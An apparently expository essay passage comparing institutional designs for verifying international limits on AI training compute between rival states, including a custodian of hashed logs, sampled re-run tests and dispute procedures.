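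Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews WAICO's founding agreement article by article. He lists its functions as matching supply and demand for AI among members, helping countries build skills, coordinating rules and technical standards, and supporting the UN's work on AI. The agreement covers only civilian uses. His list doesn't include inspecting data centres, registering chips or holding keys. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law site, proposes a WAICO with authority to monitor compliance, but the governments that signed in July founded a much weaker body.

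WAICO's rules would also suit a custodian badly. Its Council tries to reach consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. A quorum is two-thirds of all members, so with 29 members, 20 must attend, and 14 votes are enough if all 20 vote. (Magliveras says 13, which is just short of two-thirds.) The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, at which point two members could hold a meeting and one could decide alone if the other abstained.

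WAICO may accept money from companies if its Council approves. In a verification body, the same rule would let AI developers help pay their own inspectors. China, as the host state, could also access anything stored at the headquarters. These problems don't matter much for WAICO itself, which is closer to a training organisation than a verification body.

WAICO could still make a shared custodian harder to set up. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that WAICO had 38 signatories a month after its founding, while Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. Two rival blocs can't share a key safely without neutral holders, and each country that has to pick a side reduces the number of countries that could fill that role.

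### Who would be in charge?

The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions. Only some such proposals are about checking whether rivals keep an agreement, and they differ on who should run the checks.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, proposes a coalition that any country can join. An Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as the only initial members, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the verification. Scher and colleagues want few countries on the council because a larger group would take longer to change the rules. The United States and China would also verify each other independently, so neither would have to rely on the technical body.

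If the council's two members must agree, either can block a decision. Adding a third member and deciding by majority wouldn't help, because each power would fear that its rival and the third member would outvote it.

The draft's low limits make record-keeping much harder. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the limit in the running example, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would ban training it again.

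| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations (banned) | Time to reach 10²² operations (approval needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10 | 8 years | 29 days |

A chip register for this agreement would have to account for groups of ten chips, and the authorities would receive plans from many small developers who pose no danger. The authorities' approval would also work like a permission key, because developers couldn't start without it.

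Scher and colleagues also expect the coalition to disrupt others' development of superintelligence if necessary. A country deciding whether to declare its chips would have to consider that the coalition might later use the list against it. Iran has the same fear about its declared nuclear sites.

Leklem and Maheshwari prefer an independent organisation modelled on the OPCW. Its main layer would be a monitoring network that collects data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when the data look odd or a member state asks. The last layer would be a challenge inspection that starts automatically after a suspicious pattern of computing, so that no government has to accuse a great power.

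Their outline doesn't specify where the organisation would have its seat, how its members would vote or who would hold its keys. They leave staffing, access rules and how to set the triggers to later work. They do want the treaty to protect each state's own monitoring, for example by satellite. All ten such clauses in the Uppsala database come from bilateral treaties, so one in a multilateral treaty would be new. It would also help against a corrupt secretariat, because members would have their own evidence, which the secretariat had never handled.

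Automatic triggers give a lot of power to whoever sets them. Suppose the network monitors 500 sites, and each site causes a false alarm on one day in 1,000. That makes about 180 false alarms a year. If ten inspectors spend a week on each, the work will take 35 people full time, about a third of the OPCW's inspectors. A less sensitive trigger would save work but miss more cheating.

If State A knows the setting, it can stay just below it, but if only the secretariat knows, nobody can tell whether the secretariat treats A and B alike. The secretariat could give both states a hash of its settings each January and reveal the settings a year later, once it had replaced them.

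The triggers would also miss some of the cheating in the running example. A busy chip draws roughly the same power whether its work is permitted or forbidden, so grid data are more useful for finding a secret data centre than for finding a secret training run in a declared one.

### Who would hold the evidence?

The jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would hardly need an archive, because the data arrive under two locks and the site deletes them after each test. The two sides would be its members, and it would be located in a neutral country. Decisions would require unanimity, because neither side can open the data without the other. The two sides would still have to decide who employs the guards and who signs the results. If one signature were enough, the signatory could falsely certify that a test had been passed.

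On 24 November 2026, a group that includes American and Chinese researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treat the three as complementary. They expect that finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities.

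The risks of custody depend a good deal on the mix of verification methods. People who oversee an AI developer have to see its records, which makes them targets for bribery. A custodian can safely store a cryptographic proof because it doesn't reveal the data behind it. Infrastructure such as a network tap can produce hashes that anyone may keep, and the main worry is then who built and installed the tap.

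Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. If the agreement is between rival states, the auditor has to be independent of both governments. State B has little reason to accept a clean audit of state A's developers from a firm that needs a licence from A, however honest the firm's staff are. The auditor's working papers would also be a new collection of trade secrets, which a court in the auditor's home country could order the firm to hand over.

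Instead of relying on a third party, A and B could set up a bilateral commission like the one under the INF Treaty. It would have no permanent seat and would act only by agreement. Each state would store the hashes from the other's data centre along with the signed inspection records, keep its own readable logs at home and pay its own inspectors. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post that explains Cankaya's design to a general audience, argues that adversaries with no trust in each other can still make deals this way. This may be harder in practice. Asia Society warns that rivalry over chips, talent and military uses makes any bilateral discussion of AI safety vulnerable to concerns about access and verification, and a commission would consist of such discussions.

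Another possibility is a custodian with a job as narrow as PTI's. A, B and several neutral countries would own it jointly under a treaty. It would keep an append-only log of hashes and signed inspection records, with copies in at least three countries. It would also hold one share of any key that needs neutral holders. It must not hold all the neutral shares, because anyone who captured it would then have them all.

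The custodian's staff would add correctly signed entries to the log, hand out copies when the agreement required it, and record whether a state had met a deadline. Only a separate panel, which could read the log but not change it, would decide whether anyone had cheated. A and B would both approve the outside witnesses, whereas PTI chooses its own.

### Seven designs and five tests

The table shows whether one state acting alone could defeat each design. Each design is assumed to have a single headquarters and contributions from member states unless it rules them out.

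| Design | Forge the evidence? | Read it? | Block it? | Seize it? | Cut off the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China Executive Council | Hard, since each power also checks for itself | Possibly, by spying on the technical body | Yes, if both members must agree | The host state could | A large contributor could |
| Three-layer organisation | Partly, by falsifying its own grid data | Yes, but much of it is not very secret | It can't stop the alarm, but it can refuse the inspection | The host state could | A large contributor could |
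| Jointly verified data centre | No, if both sides check the machines and sign the results | No, while both locks hold | Yes, by withholding its key | The host state could, if there is only one site | Either side could |
| Oversight, proof and infrastructure | Hardest with proof | Easiest with oversight | Yes, by not taking part | Depends on where the equipment is | Depends on who pays |
| Independent audits | Yes, if it controls the auditor | Yes, through the auditor's home courts | Yes, by keeping auditors out | The auditor's home state could | Yes, if its own companies pay |
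| Bilateral commission | No, if both sides sign every record | No, because readable logs stay at home | Yes | Only its own copy | Only its own half of the work |
| Narrow custodian | Only by capturing several witnesses | No, because the custodian has only hashes | Only by withholding its own logs | Only one copy of several | Only after the reserve runs out |

Every design has a weakness, shown in the third column. An institution cannot prevent a state from refusing to cooperate, but it can discourage refusal by recording it in a way that other countries believe.

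The bilateral commission and the narrow custodian do best overall, mainly because they keep so few records and keys in one place. The jointly verified data centre comes close, but it is expensive and nobody has yet solved its security problems. If someone does, either of the other two bodies could test disputed logs there.

### State A asks for State B's logs

Suppose A suspects that B has spent the past 300 days on a forbidden training run. B declared that all 100,000 of its chips were answering users' questions, but A believes that a tenth of them were training a model, enough to pass 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. A asks for the sealed logs.

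Under either design, A gets a test of B's logs but not the logs themselves, because they contain B's models and its users' messages. The logs come in pieces that each cover 1,000 chips for one hour, which makes 720,000 pieces over the 300 days. If A is right, about 69,600 of them, or 9.7 per cent, don't match what B declared. A random sample of 46 pieces would then have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one mismatched piece. Re-running all 46 takes about two days on 1,000 chips.

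With the narrow custodian, the dispute goes like this:

1. A enters its accusation in the log, naming the site and the dates. It needs nobody's permission. The custodian checks only that the dates fall within the storage period and that A hasn't used up its requests for the year.
2. A and B each choose a random number and send the custodian its hash. Once both hashes have arrived, they reveal the numbers, which together determine the 46 pieces. Neither state can steer the choice, because it fixed its own number before it saw the other's.
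3. The custodian publishes the hashes of those 46 pieces, which it received when the chips did the work.
4. B has seven days to bring the data to a sealed room in its own data centre. Computers that A trusts and computers that B trusts both check the data against the hashes and re-run the declared work.
5. A's inspectors, B's inspectors and the custodian's staff each sign their own record of which pieces arrived and how many re-runs matched.
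6. The panel reads the three records and decides whether B broke the agreement.

B could cheat at the second step by waiting for A's number, working out which pieces the two numbers would select, and refusing to reveal its own number. The agreement therefore has to treat this as a refusal of the whole test.

The bilateral commission can do almost the same test. A already has the hashes, so it needs no custodian to publish them, and the two states can choose the sample and run the computers in the same way. A will learn just as much about B's chips, but it may not be able to convince anyone else of what it found.

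| What happens | Bilateral commission | Narrow custodian |
|---|---|---|
| B produces all the data and every re-run matches | A may drop the accusation, or repeat it in public anyway | The custodian confirms to other countries that B passed |
| B can't produce data that match a hash | B may say that A invented the hash | The custodian and the witnesses have had the same hash for months |
| The data match, but some re-runs give different results | A calls it fraud, B calls it a fault, and the commission is stuck | The panel decides |
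| B refuses the test | Other countries hear two stories | The custodian certifies that the deadline passed |
| B trained the model on secret chips elsewhere | The logs pass | The logs pass |

If A and B both sign each day's hashes, B can't later claim that A made them up, which would remove one of the commission's problems. B could stop signing on the day a forbidden run begins, but this would alert A immediately. The commission would still have no way to resolve a refusal or a dispute over a failed re-run, and these two cases are the main reason to have a third party. A third party would also protect an innocent B, which could otherwise pass every test and still face the same accusation the next month.

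Neither design helps A find secret chips, so A would have to look for them by other means. The panel should therefore say only that B's declared chips passed. Otherwise, a clean result will look like a finding that B is complying overall.

An accusation also comes after the forbidden model is finished, and it might expose a source. If only a few engineers knew when the run had started, B's security service would notice that A had named the right dates.

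Routine tests would avoid both problems. Every month, the custodian could draw 46 pieces from each state's logs without an accusation, using fresh random numbers from A and B. This keeps the best part of Leklem and Maheshwari's automatic trigger and doesn't need a secret setting. The re-runs would take 46,000 chip-hours a month, less than 0.1 per cent of what B's data centre does in that time. If B diverted a tenth of its chips, the first test would take place when the run was only a tenth complete and would have about a 99 per cent chance of selecting a false piece.

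### Who supplies the judgement?

A mechanical custodian's weakness is that many AI rules, such as a ban on dangerous abilities, can't be applied mechanically. The draft by Scher and colleagues also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence, which is even harder to enforce this way because a hash can't show whether an experiment contributes to such an advance.

The panel can judge whether a model is dangerous, so the custodian doesn't have to. The custodian makes sure that the panel has the right model and that nobody has altered the test results. Courts separate the two jobs in much the same way, with a clerk who keeps the exhibits and a judge who decides the case.

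Negotiators can also do some of the judging in advance. Shih and colleagues examine how general aims for AI can become concrete, checkable claims. "No release until three named laboratories have signed the results of an agreed test" is much easier to check than "no dangerous models", because the custodian only has to look for three signatures. The test might be a bad one, but A and B can argue about that before anyone is accused. If the US–China dialogue does compare methods of testing, it could produce the first candidates for an agreed test.

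The same approach works for failed re-runs. Suppose hardware faults cause one in 1,000 honest re-runs to fail. If each test samples 46 re-runs, an honest B would have at least one failure in about one test out of 22. If the agreement counts one failure as a breach, monthly tests will produce a false finding of breach against B about every two years.

If a conviction requires two failures in the same sample, only about one test in 1,000 leads to a wrongful conviction. If a state has falsified a tenth of its records, the test still catches it about 95 per cent of the time. This assumes that the faults are unrelated, but one software bug could spoil dozens of re-runs at once, so B must be able to explain the failures to the panel before they count against it.

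These replies seem good enough for limits on computation. They are much weaker for a ban on research, because the evidence would come mostly from interviews and whistleblowers, and nearly everything would depend on the panel. A custodian could stop anyone from altering an interview record, but A and B would still fight over who sits on the panel. Rivals who want a mechanical custodian should start with rules about chips and training runs and leave research for later.

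### When the technology changes

The other serious objection is that AI changes faster than treaties. Leklem and Maheshwari observe that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules, which date from 1997, still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed. A limit on training runs could be out of date within a few years, since developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. If the amount needed halves every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take an eighth of that in three years. A's data centre could then produce it in less than four days without breaking the limit.

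Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. If there are only two parties and both must agree to lower a limit, the state that benefits from a loose limit can refuse. The treaty could instead halve the limit every year unless both agree to keep it unchanged. A state that refused to negotiate would then get the stricter limit.

The stricter limit would require more precise records. Once the limit had been halved seven times, about 780 of today's chips could exceed it in 29 days, compared with the 100,000 chips needed now. An inspectorate that could once safely overlook a few thousand missing chips would have to find them.

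The custodian's own work would change more slowly. A hash is equally useful for logs from current and future models, so most changes in AI would affect only the annexes that specify what to log and how to test it. Cryptographic methods also weaken over time, but usually with some warning. Before a hash function became breakable, A and B would have to rehash their stored logs with a new one, and inspectors would check a sample of the files against the old hashes to make sure that nobody had swapped them.

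All seven designs depend on somebody knowing where the chips are, so better record-keeping would not help if advanced training stopped needing thousands of specialised chips in a few large buildings. Scher and colleagues warn that robust verification could become impossible if hardware spreads, the supply chain becomes less concentrated, or AI research develops rapid feedback loops, and that each of these becomes more likely the longer governments wait.
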